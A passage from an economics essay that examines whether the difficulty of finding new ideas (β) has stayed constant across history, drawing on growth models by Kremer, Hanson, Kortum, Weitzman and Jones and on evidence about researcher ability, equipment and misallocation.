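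The evidence from isolated regions is useful here because it doesn't depend on changes over time. The argument about science is less convincing than it was in 1993. A modern β of 3.1 corresponds to a φ of about −2, which means that past discoveries have made the next absolute improvement harder, despite systematic science. More importantly, these are arguments against a theory in which people don't matter at all. They don't rule out a rise in β from, say, 1 to 3 if people matter throughout.

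Kremer also tested whether the relation between population and its growth rate changed at particular dates, using the Chow test, which compares one line fitted to the whole sample with separate lines for the periods before and after a date. He found no significant break at 1800 with data up to 1990, but he did find one when he ended the sample in 1960, before population growth began to slow. He thought it plausible that research had become more productive by 1800. If so, either people had become better at inventing (a rise in δ), or they had come upon a group of related inventions that made each other easier (a temporary fall in β). A test on population growth can't distinguish between these explanations. Kremer also warned that researchers find breaks too easily with such tests when they look at the data before choosing the date.

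### If only the population response changed

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth since about 1900 without changing the exponents. Until the late nineteenth century, the feedback between population and ideas made growth accelerate. From about 1880, richer families in developed countries had fewer children, so extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous, which weakened the feedback.

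The later part of Kremer's model has a similar mechanism. Population takes time to respond to income, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. Above a certain income, population growth falls. If β is above zero, technological progress may still speed up for a while before settling at a steady rate, because the effects of earlier population growth are delayed.

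We can check Davidson's account with a condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive for a future economy in which AI systems can do people's work. The algebra is the same for a past economy in which output determined the number of people. If a fixed share of output pays for research, growth accelerates when

r + (combined share of the inputs that grow with output) > 1

In Kremer's example, labour's share is 0.6, capital's is 0.3 and land's is 0.1. While population responds to output, the shares of labour and capital are both added to an r of 0.32, so the total is 1.22 and growth accelerates. Once population stops responding, only capital's share is added, so the total falls to 0.62 and growth no longer accelerates, although r has not changed.

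This supports Davidson's reply to the rival explanation that growth stopped accelerating because the returns to research worsened. He reports that in several growth models, growth would have continued to accelerate in the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with the sharply diminishing returns economists observe. In the same models, the fall in births would have ended the acceleration even if the returns to research had diminished much more slowly. He still thinks it is reasonable to be uncertain about why the acceleration ended.

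However, the condition holds for a wide range of exponents. With these shares and λ at 1, any constant β between about 1.4 and 10 gives acceleration before the change and none after it. β could also have doubled from 1.5 to 3 in the meantime without changing the broad pattern. Davidson's account shows that β need not have changed, but we can't tell whether it did from a history of acceleration followed by steady growth. The result again depends on land. If land's share was one third and there was no capital, the total before 1880 is 0.99, just too low for acceleration.

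The same limit applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that semi-endogenous theory covers both periods. They point out that it predicts accelerating growth in a Malthusian economy and slower growth when population growth slows. Those predictions support using the same form of equation for both periods, but they don't require β to have the same value in each.

The dates fit the rich countries better than the world. In Kremer's figures, world population growth was still rising long after 1880, from 0.8% a year in the 1900s to 2% in the 1960s. This matters less if rich countries did most of the research, but then world population is a poor measure of research input for that period. Growth was steady because research effort happened to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which the fall in births did not guarantee. Davidson puts about 75% probability on the view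 that population growth ultimately explains the modern record, and accepts that steady growth might be only a temporary phase.

### Separate growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) explains the long acceleration as a series of modes, each with its own constant growth rate, rather than as the product of a single relation. In Hanson's preferred version, world output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single curve of ever-accelerating growth, though we would expect a closer fit because it has more adjustable parameters.

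Hanson suggests that a new growth mode starts in a small part of the economy and changes overall growth only once that part is large. In his fit, farming replaced hunting abruptly, probably because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, and the transition between them was gradual. He adds that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, in which case population still matters, but as a threshold.

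β could have been the same for hunters, farmers and modern researchers, despite their separate growth modes, if δ jumped between eras. If population grows at a constant rate within an era, the elasticity of that rate with respect to population is zero, so λ equals s × β. With λ at 1 and a land share, s, of one third, β is 3, which is almost exactly the modern estimate. Under these conditions, a rise in δ raises population growth permanently, instead of only temporarily as it normally would.

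The difficulty is that δ would have to rise about 250-fold at the start of farming for the doubling time to fall from 224,000 years to 909. With Kremer's figures, it would have to rise only six- or sevenfold, because they show growth already speeding up among foragers. Growth among foragers looks constant in Hanson's data because he replaced the older population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC with about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

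Neither replacement is secure. Roodman points out that the earlier one comes from genetic evidence about our ancestors, who may have been only part of the population. The later one seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the area and density it is based on multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million. The case for one constant growth rate among foragers is therefore weak.

The industrial mode has problems too. In Hanson's preferred fit, it overtakes the older modes in 2020, with growth still speeding up towards a doubling every six years. But by Roodman's count, world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019. A simpler version of the model has a more realistic doubling time of 15 years, but to fit the data it needs an additional mode, from 1730 to 1903, that Hanson finds hard to interpret.

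He looks for signs of the industrial mode before it dominated the economy, and finds that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. This growth rate of 4.7% a year is close to that of American research effort since the 1930s. Journals record results as well as effort, so they are an imperfect measure of research effort. But if research effort grew at close to this rate, the industrial era may have differed from the farming era because effort grew faster, with no change in β.

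Ben Garfinkel, another sceptic of a single law, doubts that new ideas were the main cause of growth before the Industrial Revolution. Davidson reports that Garfinkel favours one slow step up in growth around that time. World growth rose throughout 1500 to 1900, which fits one slow step as well as a continuous acceleration. If Garfinkel is right about ideas, ancient population growth is weak evidence about β, because populations may have grown for other reasons, such as a better climate or the spread of existing crops. The ordering of the isolated regions is some evidence against this view, and Davidson concludes that the feedback between people and ideas probably mattered, along with important structural changes around the Industrial Revolution.

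### Where fixed parameters fail

Roodman provides the most systematic test of whether one set of parameters fits the whole period from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, growth in world output depends on the level of output, a constant rate of depreciation and random shocks. For each date, he calculated the range of outcomes that the model predicted from the previous observation, and where actual output fell within that range. If the parameters were stable, output should fall at varying points in the range, with no pattern.

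Most observations are close to the middle of the predicted range. But output moved steadily higher in that range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and from 1960 it moved lower at every observation. Both departures became clearer when Roodman refitted the model for each date using only earlier data. During the first century of industrialisation, world output was well above what earlier history implied, and since 1960 it has been well below.

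The good fit to ancient data is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman had no direct estimate of income per person for most dates before 1500 and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose with population. The two departures from the fit come from the period with the best records.

We would expect the shortfall since 1960 if the exponents stayed constant and population stopped responding to output. The nineteenth-century excess is harder to reconcile with a single law, because growth rose by more than the size of the economy could explain. The model has only one variable, so we can't use it to identify the cause, but a rise in research effort or in δ is more likely than a lower β, because a lower β takes effect only gradually.

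## Could the parameter be a property of the ideas themselves?

Comparing eras may show whether β changed, but not why we should expect it to be constant. The best reason comes from models that treat research as a search through possible techniques, a few of which are far better than the rest. In these models, β measures how rare the very good techniques are. That rarity is a property of the techniques themselves, so β would be the same whether foragers or a corporate laboratory were searching.

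### Research as a series of draws

Samuel Kortum set out such a model in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994). Researchers have ideas at a steady rate, and each idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of techniques. Producers use the best technique drawn so far.

Suppose the distribution is Pareto, which means that the chance that a draw is better than x is x^(−θ), where θ (theta) is the tail exponent. If θ is 2, one draw in four is better than 2 and one in 16 is better than 4. A higher θ makes excellent techniques rarer.

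After N draws, we expect N × x^(−θ) of them to be better than x. The best draw is roughly the quality that we expect only one draw to exceed, so we set this expression equal to 1 and solve for x:

best of N draws ≈ N^(1/θ)

Luck will push the result for any single product above or below this value, but it averages out over many products.

Now let A be the best technique, so that N = A^θ. Since A grows 1/θ times as fast as N, and N grows by the year's draws divided by all earlier draws,

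growth rate of A = (draws per researcher / θ) × R × A^(−θ)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = θ. When technology doubles, the chance that a new draw improves on it falls by a factor of 2^θ, but the average percentage gain from an improvement stays the same.

In this model, researchers affect idea production only through the number of draws they make. Better training or faster communication would raise δ, and duplicated work would lower λ, but none of these changes would affect θ. The model therefore strongly supports a constant θ.

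Kortum chose the Pareto distribution because he wanted to explain why the number of American patents had stayed roughly flat while research employment and productivity grew. Whatever the distribution, the Nth draw has a one in N chance of being the best so far. So if cumulative draws grow at a steady rate and researchers patent each new best draw, the number of patents per year stays flat. For flat patenting to produce steady productivity growth, each patent must bring the same average percentage gain however advanced technology is. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property.

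The differences between fields also support this view. American researchers worked on semiconductors and on farming in the same decades and under broadly similar institutions. Yet when both fields are measured by productivity, β is about 0.3 for the semiconductor industry and 1.6 or more for agriculture. Different values of θ would explain the gap more easily than different kinds of researcher. But this evidence supports a separate constant for each field and counts against a single constant for all ideas.

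### What researchers learn from earlier finds

Chips are hard to explain with a fixed distribution. β is about 0.2 when progress is measured by transistor counts. If θ were also 0.2, half of all successful draws would multiply the number of transistors at least 32-fold, since 2^(1/0.2) is 32. But the number grew fairly smoothly. Separate draws for the many parts of a chip and its manufacture might explain this, but it seems more likely that engineers learned from each generation of chips where to look for the next.

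*Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on Kortum's model, shows how to include this kind of learning. The chance of improving on the current technique is (X/A)^θ, where X is the lowest quality that a draw can have. If researchers keep searching the same distribution, X is fixed and β equals θ. If they learn from each advance to aim higher, so that X rises in proportion to A, the chance of success stays constant and β is zero. The published version of Kortum's model, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), also lets the distributions improve as research accumulates.

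Between these extremes, suppose that X rises as A^m, with m between 0 and 1. The chance of success is then proportional to A^(−θ(1 − m)), so

β = θ × (1 − m)

With θ at 3 and m at about 0.93, β is 0.2, the same as for chips, but the median improvement is only 26%. So β may be low because researchers learn a lot from earlier finds, even if excellent techniques are rare. Only θ is a property of the ideas themselves, and m could depend on how people record and teach what they know.

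Kortum's 1994 paper gives another reason for caution in inferring θ from economic growth. In his model, a 1% rise in accumulated research raises productivity by 1/θ per cent. Statistical studies generally found an increase of less than 0.1%, which implies a θ above 10. The figure of about 3 for the American economy comes from attributing all productivity growth to measured research. With a θ above 10, industrial research would account for only 10% to 20% of that growth.

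### Thinner tails

β is constant in the search model only if the tail of the distribution (the part containing the very best techniques) is Pareto. Nobody can inspect the techniques that remain to be found, so we have to infer the shape of the tail from past progress.

For any tail, let T be the percentage by which the chance of beating the current technique falls when A rises by 1%. Then β equals T plus the percentage by which T rises for the same rise in A. For a Pareto tail, T is always θ, so the second term is zero and β is θ. For an exponential tail, where the chance of beating x is e^(−θx), T is θA and the second term is 1, so β is 1 + θA and rises as technology improves.

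In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) derives how quickly the best draw improves for several distributions. The last column of the table shows what the rule above implies for each distribution.

| Tail | Best of N draws grows roughly as | β |
|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto, with chance 1/log x | e^N | 0 |
| Pareto | N^(1/θ) | θ |
| Lognormal | e^√(log N) | rises slowly, with log A |
| Exponential | log N | 1 + θA |
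| Normal | √(log N) | rises roughly with A² |

The first row reproduces Romer's model. Jones treats it only as an illustration, partly because it implies that firms are far more unequal in size than they really are.

An ordinary search of an exponential tail fits the modern record badly. In such a search, β also equals 1 + log N, so it would be about 15 after a million draws. To match the American record, in which research productivity fell 41-fold while technology tripled, β would have to start at about 2.3 in the 1930s and reach 5. That starting value implies that researchers had made only about four useful draws per product by then, which is hard to believe.

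A lognormal tail is much harder to rule out. We can choose its spread so that, starting from a million draws, β rises only from about 3.0 to 3.4 while technology triples. Separate estimates for parts of the American record range from 1.6 to 5.2, so we could not detect such a small drift in them. The drift could still matter over a longer period, because β would keep rising.

### When ideas are combinations of other ideas

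So far the number of draws has depended only on how much research people do. But many inventions combine earlier ones, so each discovery also adds to what people can try next. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 100 ideas can form 4,950.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, builds a growth model on this fact, using the example of an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to make new ones. At first, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, there are enough resources to investigate every possible new idea. More ideas then mean more combinations and faster progress, so β is negative. Later there are more combinations than anyone can investigate, and the limit is the effort available for turning them into something usable. The number of untried combinations stops mattering, and β depends on how the cost of investigating them changes. In Weitzman's account,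 then, β should rise from below zero as effort becomes scarce. (Some economists, including Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, expect AI to ease this limit by predicting which combinations are valuable.)

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar process to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people modify and combine existing goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years. Change is slow for most of that time because there are few goods to combine, and then a sudden take-off becomes certain. No parameter has to change around 1800. But a process that only accelerates can't explain a century of fairly steady American growth, so the explanation also needs something like Weitzman's limit on effort after the take-off.

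Jones combines Weitzman's approach with Kortum's. He treats each idea as a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, which gives 2^N possible recipes. If the distribution of recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best of K draws grows as log K. Because log(2^N) is proportional to N, the quality of the best recipe rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, and steady growth in ingredients produces steady growth in technology. With a normal tail, technology grows half as fast as the number of ingredients.

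We can also calculate β for this model. Suppose that the best recipe grows as N^(1/b), where b is 1 for an exponential tail and 2 for a normal one, and that new ingredients also take research:

growth rate of N = constant × R^λ × N^(−c)

Here c measures how much harder it becomes to increase the number of ingredients by a given percentage as that number grows. Replacing N with A^b gives β = b × c, which is constant. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, c is 1, and β is 1 for an exponential tail and 2 for a normal tail. A normal tail would give the modern estimate of 3.1 only if c were about 1.55.

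Jones's model therefore allows a constant β without a Pareto tail, but only for certain thin tails. If the tail were lognormal, growth would keep accelerating as the number of researchers rose, but if it were much thinner than a normal distribution's, even this many recipes would add only a fixed amount to technology each year.

The model also requires researchers to evaluate an enormous number of recipes, because each additional ingredient doubles the total. Jones replies that people can reject most bad combinations immediately (his example is chicken ice cream) and that chess grandmasters find good moves among a vast number of possibilities. This is plausible where researchers can use a theory to rule out recipes. If they have to test each recipe separately, the number they evaluate grows only in line with research effort, and growth from a thin-tailed distribution fades.

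### Testing the models with patents and drugs

When growth is steady, Kortum's model predicts a constant number of patents, while Jones's predicts a rising number. In Jones's model, improvements are drawn from a thin tail and become smaller in percentage terms, so steady growth requires more and more of them.

Kortum set out to explain why American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Changes in patent law may account for part of the surge, but Jones finds that grants rose between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 classes of technology. One count of breakthrough patents, those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose fourfold from 1900 to 1980 but was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980, as Kortum would predict.

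The conclusion depends heavily on whether patents by foreign inventors are counted. Kortum excluded them because they mostly result from research abroad, and he found no trend from 1952 to 1990 in patenting by French, German, British or American inventors in their own countries. Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. Jones's choice suits a theory of growth better, so the evidence weakly favours thin tails and combinations.

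*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) gives more direct evidence that combinations matter. It breaks patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the chemical building blocks that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in new ways and only 13% introduced a new group. In a model fitted to these data, growth falls to zero in the long run if firms can't recombine known groups, because new groups become harder and harder to find.

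Patent data suggest that the supply of combinations may also need replenishing. *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy 2018) found that inventors had made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. Jones cites a study that seems to show the opposite, with the share of patents based on a new combination rising from 50% in the nineteenth century to over 75% in recent decades. Both results could be right if inventors now build larger combinations out of technologies that others have already connected.

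### Do new topics replace exhausted ones?

A constant β could also arise if each field runs out of good ideas but new fields open often enough to keep overall progress going. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, looks for this pattern in economics. It uses software to sort over 300,000 abstracts published between 1950 and 2020 into 90 topics.

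For 62 of the topics, the topic's share of all papers rose to a single peak and then fell. The shares of another eight were still rising, and those of five fell throughout. Total publications grew over the whole period, and lasting new combinations of topics kept appearing. Aghion and colleagues conclude that ideas eventually become harder to find within each topic but not in economics as a whole.

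The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weak. A topic's share can fall just because other topics are growing faster, and the number of papers in a typical topic continued to rise after its share peaked. Several measures of quality, including how widely later papers drew on the work, showed no decline. Economists may have moved to newer topics because they found them more interesting, even though the old ones could still yield plenty of good research.

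The second half depends on the benchmark. The number of papers grew by 3.2% a year while the number of authors grew by 4.7%, so papers per author fell by nearly two thirds over 70 years. Aghion and colleagues reply that economists increasingly publish in journals outside the sample, which is a reasonable objection to the author count. But even if each author had kept producing the same number of papers, β would be 1 with papers as the measure of technology, because a constant number of authors would add a constant number of papers each year. The reported growth rates give a β of about 1.5.

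The "reset" they describe is also closer to recombination than to the opening of new fields. Their method fixes the number of topics at 90 for the whole period, and their evidence of renewal is that new pairs of topics form and last at least ten years. The number of new pairs per year did not decline, but the number of authors rose about 25-fold, so each new pair came with far more research than before.

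### How a changing mix of fields moves β

To see how much moving research between fields can change an economy's β, suppose that farming and electronics each make up half of an economy, with a constant β of 4 in farming and 0.5 in electronics. Technology in both fields starts at 1. At that level, 100 researchers can improve either field by 1% a year, which adds 0.5% to the whole economy. All the researchers work on farming until its technology has doubled, and then they all move to electronics.

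| Stage | Farming | Electronics | Whole economy | Yearly growth per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| Farming has doubled | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.03% |
| Researchers move | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.50% |
| Electronics has doubled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.35% |

During the first stage, research productivity falls 16-fold while the economy's technology rises by 41%, so β for the economy is 8. This is twice farming's own β because farming is only half the economy. In the electronics stage, the economy's β is 1. Comparing only the first row with the last would give 0.5, because the move to electronics restored research productivity without changing technology.

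Real researchers would move before farming became so unproductive. If they always go where they add most to growth, and each field keeps its share of the economy, the economy's β is constant and equals the harmonic mean of the fields' values. Here that is 0.89. The harmonic mean gives most weight to low values, since most of the progress happens where ideas stay easy to find, but a small field still can't lower β by much. If a field with a β of 0.2 makes up 1% of the economy and β is 4 everywhere else, the economy's β is about 3.4.

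An economy can therefore have a stable β for reasons that have little to do with the tail of any distribution, and β could also shift between eras because researchers moved slowly or badly, or because people wanted different things.

### Did farming, steam and computing open new distributions?

Each of these inventions gave people new techniques to look for. In the search model, if typical draws from the new distribution are better than those from the old one but θ is the same, X rises, which has the same effect as a rise in δ and leaves β unchanged. If θ is different, β changes as research moves into the new field.

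A plot of research productivity against technology would in principle distinguish these cases. But it requires records of research effort from before and after the invention, and we have none for farming or steam.

For farming, the population figures suggest a six- or sevenfold rise in δ. To produce this, typical draws had to become about 80% better if θ was 3.1, or about eight times as good if θ was 0.9. The jump is compatible with both values, so we can't learn θ from it.

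Fields older than steam power offer a better test of its role. Water power, for example, also began to improve much faster in the eighteenth century. If steam had only opened a new distribution of ideas, progress should have sped up only in steam engines and the machines they drove. The faster progress in water power suggests that people had become better at searching in general, although steam may have opened a new distribution as well.

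The chip records begin in 1971, when computing was already a field, so they can't show what happened to the economy's β when chips arrived. The economy's implied β was lower after the 1980s than in the decades before. A shift of research towards computing could have contributed to the fall, but so could the recovery of productivity growth.

Jones doubts that the distribution needs to shift. He argues that all past and future technologies can belong to a single fixed distribution, which people explore in a certain order because some ideas are ingredients of others. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors. On this view, steam and computing were ingredients that let people reach more of the same distribution.

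Historical evidence probably can't refute this, because we can always describe several distributions as parts of one larger one. Whether one field's past β is a good guide to the next field's matters more than how we describe the distributions. A forecast of chip progress based on crop research would have been badly wrong.

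## How much depends on who does research and how it is organised?

Economists infer how rare good techniques are from how much growth each researcher produces. Anything that makes the average researcher less productive over time therefore raises their estimate of β, even if good techniques are as common as ever. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the problem to a car that needs more and more fuel to keep accelerating. The engine may be reaching its limits or the road may have become steeper, and the driver can't tell which from fuel use and speed alone.

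American TFP grew by about 1.6% a year between the 1930s and the early 2000s. If λ is 1 and some outside cause lowered each researcher's output by 1% a year, the estimate of β would be too high by 1/1.6, or about 0.6. Under the same assumption, outside causes would have had to lower output per researcher about thirtyfold over those 70 years to produce an estimate of 3.1 when the true β was zero.

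### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2009) built a theory of innovation on the fact that people are born with none of their society's knowledge. As that knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Each researcher then contributes less, whether they study for longer and have fewer years left for research, or learn a narrower field and depend on colleagues for the rest.

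He looked for these responses in American patent records. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the number of inventors per patent rose by roughly 15% per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields. Teams were also larger, and inventors more specialised, in fields that built on more earlier work. Age at first patent hardly differed between fields. He argues that this is because inventors in fields with more earlier work learn a smaller part of their field instead of studying for longer.

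These trends could have other causes. Students may stay in education because employers want higher degrees, and cheap travel and communication make it easier to work in teams. The best later check avoids this problem by using a sudden increase in available knowledge. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West, and much of their work became available there when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) found that teams then grew more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet work had been strongest. Better communication should have affected all branches, so this is good evidence that a larger stock of knowledge leads to larger teams.

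Less direct evidence comes from *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2026), which examined nearly 500,000 economics publications and working papers since 1886 and found that the mix of junior and senior economists in research teams had remained stable. If young economists were taking much longer to become useful, we might expect teams to rely more on senior ones. But a team could keep the same mix while its members specialised more narrowly, so the stable mix is only weak evidence against the theory.

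### Which parameter does the burden change?

The burden grows with the technology level, so it mainly affects β. Suppose that a researcher's effective contribution falls in proportion to A^(−b), where b measures how quickly the burden grows, and that β would be β₀ without it. Replacing R with R × A^(−b) gives

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−(β₀ + λb))

The measured β is therefore β₀ + λb. Only β₀ could describe the ideas themselves, while b depends on how quickly people learn and how much old knowledge they still need. A new theory can lower the burden by replacing many separate facts with one principle.

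The other parameters may change too. If a better textbook lets everybody learn 10% faster but the amount to learn keeps growing at the same rate, δ rises and β stays the same. The easier access to knowledge that Mokyr describes may have had this effect. If larger teams waste more time on coordination because more people are working at once, λ falls.

We can roughly estimate b from the patent trends. If inventors start 0.6 years later each decade, they would start about four years later after 70 years. If a research career once lasted 35 years, this shortens it by about 12%, which adds only about 0.1 to β. Larger teams could matter much more. If a patent takes 15% more inventors each decade and is worth no more than before, output per inventor falls by 1.4% a year, which adds about 0.9 to β. The 0.9 is an upper limit because larger teams may produce better inventions. It also assumes that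 a trend measured late in the century applied throughout.

### Has the average researcher become less able?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, propose a different reason why output per researcher has fallen. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, the later expansion of the research workforce must have drawn in less able people. They estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

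Here, "researchers" includes only graduates who work in scientific, engineering and related jobs and say that research or development is their main activity. Researchers grew from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force, but fell as a share of graduates because the number of graduates grew even faster.

Nobody has a direct measure of research ability over this period, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, people differ in general ability, in ability at research and in ability at other graduate work. They decide first whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers. Two facts about earnings determine how much ability falls as research expands:

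- Researchers' earnings became more unequal, as we would expect if the profession had kept its ablest members while adding weaker ones. The same happened among other graduates.
- Researchers who later left for other work had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. This suggests that people on the margin of leaving research are less able than the average researcher.

Nearly all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the expansion of college education. Graduates' choice between research and other work slightly raised that average, because research took a shrinking share of graduates and tended to keep the more able ones.

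This correction lowers their β from 1.72 to 0.93, so falling ability explains about 46% of the decline they measure. The exact share is uncertain because their figures for the number of researchers aren't quite consistent. They use growth of 2.6% a year in this calculation, but elsewhere they report a more than sixfold rise over the 57 years, which is at least 3.1% a year. With 3.1%, the correction lowers β from 2.1 to 1.3, and ability explains 38% of the decline.

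Even Ekerdt and Wu's uncorrected β is well below the 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues' published figures, because they start in 1960 and count people instead of spending. The two corrections for ability overlap, because the one-point wage adjustment in Bloom and colleagues' 2019 appendix already allows for less able graduates. Ekerdt and Wu's 49% fall is about 1.2% a year, so it mostly supports that adjustment, and we shouldn't subtract both.

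### How reliable is the estimate of ability?

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that selection caused the whole rise in inequality among graduates. American earnings became more unequal for many other reasons, and inequality also rose among workers without degrees, though by less. If selection caused only 90% of the rise, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% smaller, based on sensitivity figures in the appendix to a newer version of the paper (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026).

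They also assume that graduates of all levels of general ability are equally likely to choose research. If the ablest are more likely to do so, which seems plausible, the expansion of colleges lowered ability among researchers by less than the model implies.

Some outside evidence supports Ekerdt and Wu. Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee found that the extra pay for a degree would have been about 30% higher if the average ability of graduates had not declined between 1960 and 2000, and Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32%. The newer version of their paper, which estimates a fall of 52.6% by 2021, adds aptitude test scores from two groups of young Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Scores among those who became scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later group, while scores among other workers did not change in this way.

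Immigration might have offset a small part of the decline. For 1970 to 2021, the fall in the model is 37.6% if immigrants and natives have the same average ability, and 31.7% if every difference between them reflects ability. The second assumption implies that the average immigrant is 85% better at research than the average native, which Ekerdt and Wu reasonably reject as implausible.

Ekerdt and Wu's patent evidence is less convincing. Adjusted for the year of the patent, citations were about 43% lower for inventors who first patented in the 2010s than for those who first patented in the 1980s. But among inventors patenting in the same year, those who started in a later decade always have less experience. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, and add that a growing burden of knowledge might also explain part of the result.

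Falling average ability and a λ below 1 both mean that twice as many researchers produce less than twice the growth, but average ability falls only while researchers become a larger share of the workforce. If the population doubles and that share stays constant, average ability doesn't change, while duplication of effort gets worse. Correcting for ability therefore matters most for long-run forecasts. With the population growing at 1% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises forecast long-run growth in income per person from 0.58% a year to 1.08%.

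### Researchers need equipment

The idea production function has no separate term for research equipment such as telescopes. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) add one, called R&D capital, and estimate the function for the United States from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications as the output. They conclude that the problem is a shortage of research capital rather than of ideas.

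The main estimate by Growiec and colleagues is an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers and equipment. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. An elasticity of 0.7 means that if researchers become 1% more expensive relative to equipment, laboratories use 0.7% more equipment per researcher. When the elasticity is below 1, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

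For example, with an elasticity of 0.75 and equal weights on equipment (K) and researchers (R), the combined input is

(½ × K^(−1/3) + ½ × R^(−1/3))^(−3)

If researchers and equipment both start at 1 and equipment stays unchanged, doubling the number of researchers raises the combined input by 39%, and a tenfold increase raises it about 2.5-fold. No increase in researchers alone can raise it more than eightfold. An economist who counted only researchers would calculate a λ of about 0.5 from the first doubling and a lower one from each later doubling.

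Leaving out equipment can also distort the estimate of β in either direction. If equipment grows more slowly than the number of researchers, each researcher has less to work with and produces less, which makes the estimate too high. If equipment grows faster, it hides some of the increasing difficulty, and the estimate is too low.

In Growiec and colleagues' own data, research capital grew faster, by 3.4% a year compared with 2.1% for researchers. We can calculate a simple β from their average growth rates, with patents in force as the technology level and λ at 1. It is about 0.5 if we count only researchers and about 0.8 if we give capital and researchers equal weight. Including equipment therefore raises β. (Both values are far below 3.1 because patents grew faster than TFP, which changes the unit of technology.)

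Growiec and colleagues reach a different conclusion partly because they let the productivity of each input change. They find that researchers became about 1% more productive each year, while the productivity of capital rose and fell in cycles, and that the effective supply of capital grew more slowly than that of researchers. But researchers' numbers and productivity together grew by only about 3.1% a year, more slowly than the stock of capital. The effective supply of capital could have lagged on average only if capital became less productive, which is hard to distinguish from ideas becoming harder to find with the same equipment.

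The rest of the difference comes from the benchmark, because they count research output as the number of new patents, not as a percentage of existing ones. After allowing for both inputs, they find no lasting decline in research productivity by this measure. That means a β of about 1, not zero, as with the steady gains in corn yields.

Their measures of both inputs are also questionable. They build the capital stock from the national accounts' figures for R&D investment, which statisticians value largely at the cost of doing research, including researchers' pay. The result is closer to accumulated past research than to laboratories and computers. Growiec and colleagues' earlier draft, *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, counts researchers using a broad set of occupations that includes dentists, pharmacists and chiropractors, though it also tries a narrower set. The finding that equipment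 and researchers complement each other is plausible, but these data are weak evidence that a lack of equipment explains the modern β.

Bloom and colleagues include equipment in research spending, but dividing that spending by wages treats a $100,000 instrument as equivalent to one researcher who costs $100,000. If instruments have become cheaper relative to wages, research input has grown faster than they estimate, and β is again too low.

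### Are researchers working in the wrong places?

Research may also produce less growth because talented people work for the wrong firms or on the wrong projects. A constant amount of such misallocation would lower δ but leave β unchanged. Only worsening misallocation would make β look higher than it is.

*Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) examines the careers of about 760,000 American inventors, who increasingly work for large, established firms. An inventor hired by an established firm earned 12.6% more than one hired by a young firm, but produced 6% to 11% less innovation. Akcigit and Goldschlag suggest that established firms sometimes hire inventors to keep them away from potential competitors and then leave their ideas unused. This resembles the rivalry in the Census Bureau working paper, except that the idea never reaches the market.

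The effect on individual inventors is too small to explain much of β. Even if every inventor had moved from a young firm to an established one, an 11% loss over 70 years would add only about 0.1 to β. The damage could be larger if the unused ideas would have transformed whole industries, but inventors' own patent records can't show that.

Nils Lehr compares the returns to research across firms. If research money went where it did the most good, the last dollar spent would earn about the same return at every firm. He finds large and lasting differences among listed American firms, and attributes part of the slowdown in growth to worsening allocation of research spending. These differences are hard to interpret, because a high return may reflect luck, a risky project or market power rather than too little research.

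Some university researchers fail to get funding for reasons that seem unrelated to their productivity. Myers and Tham note that economists have struggled to measure how much this slows the overall production of knowledge.

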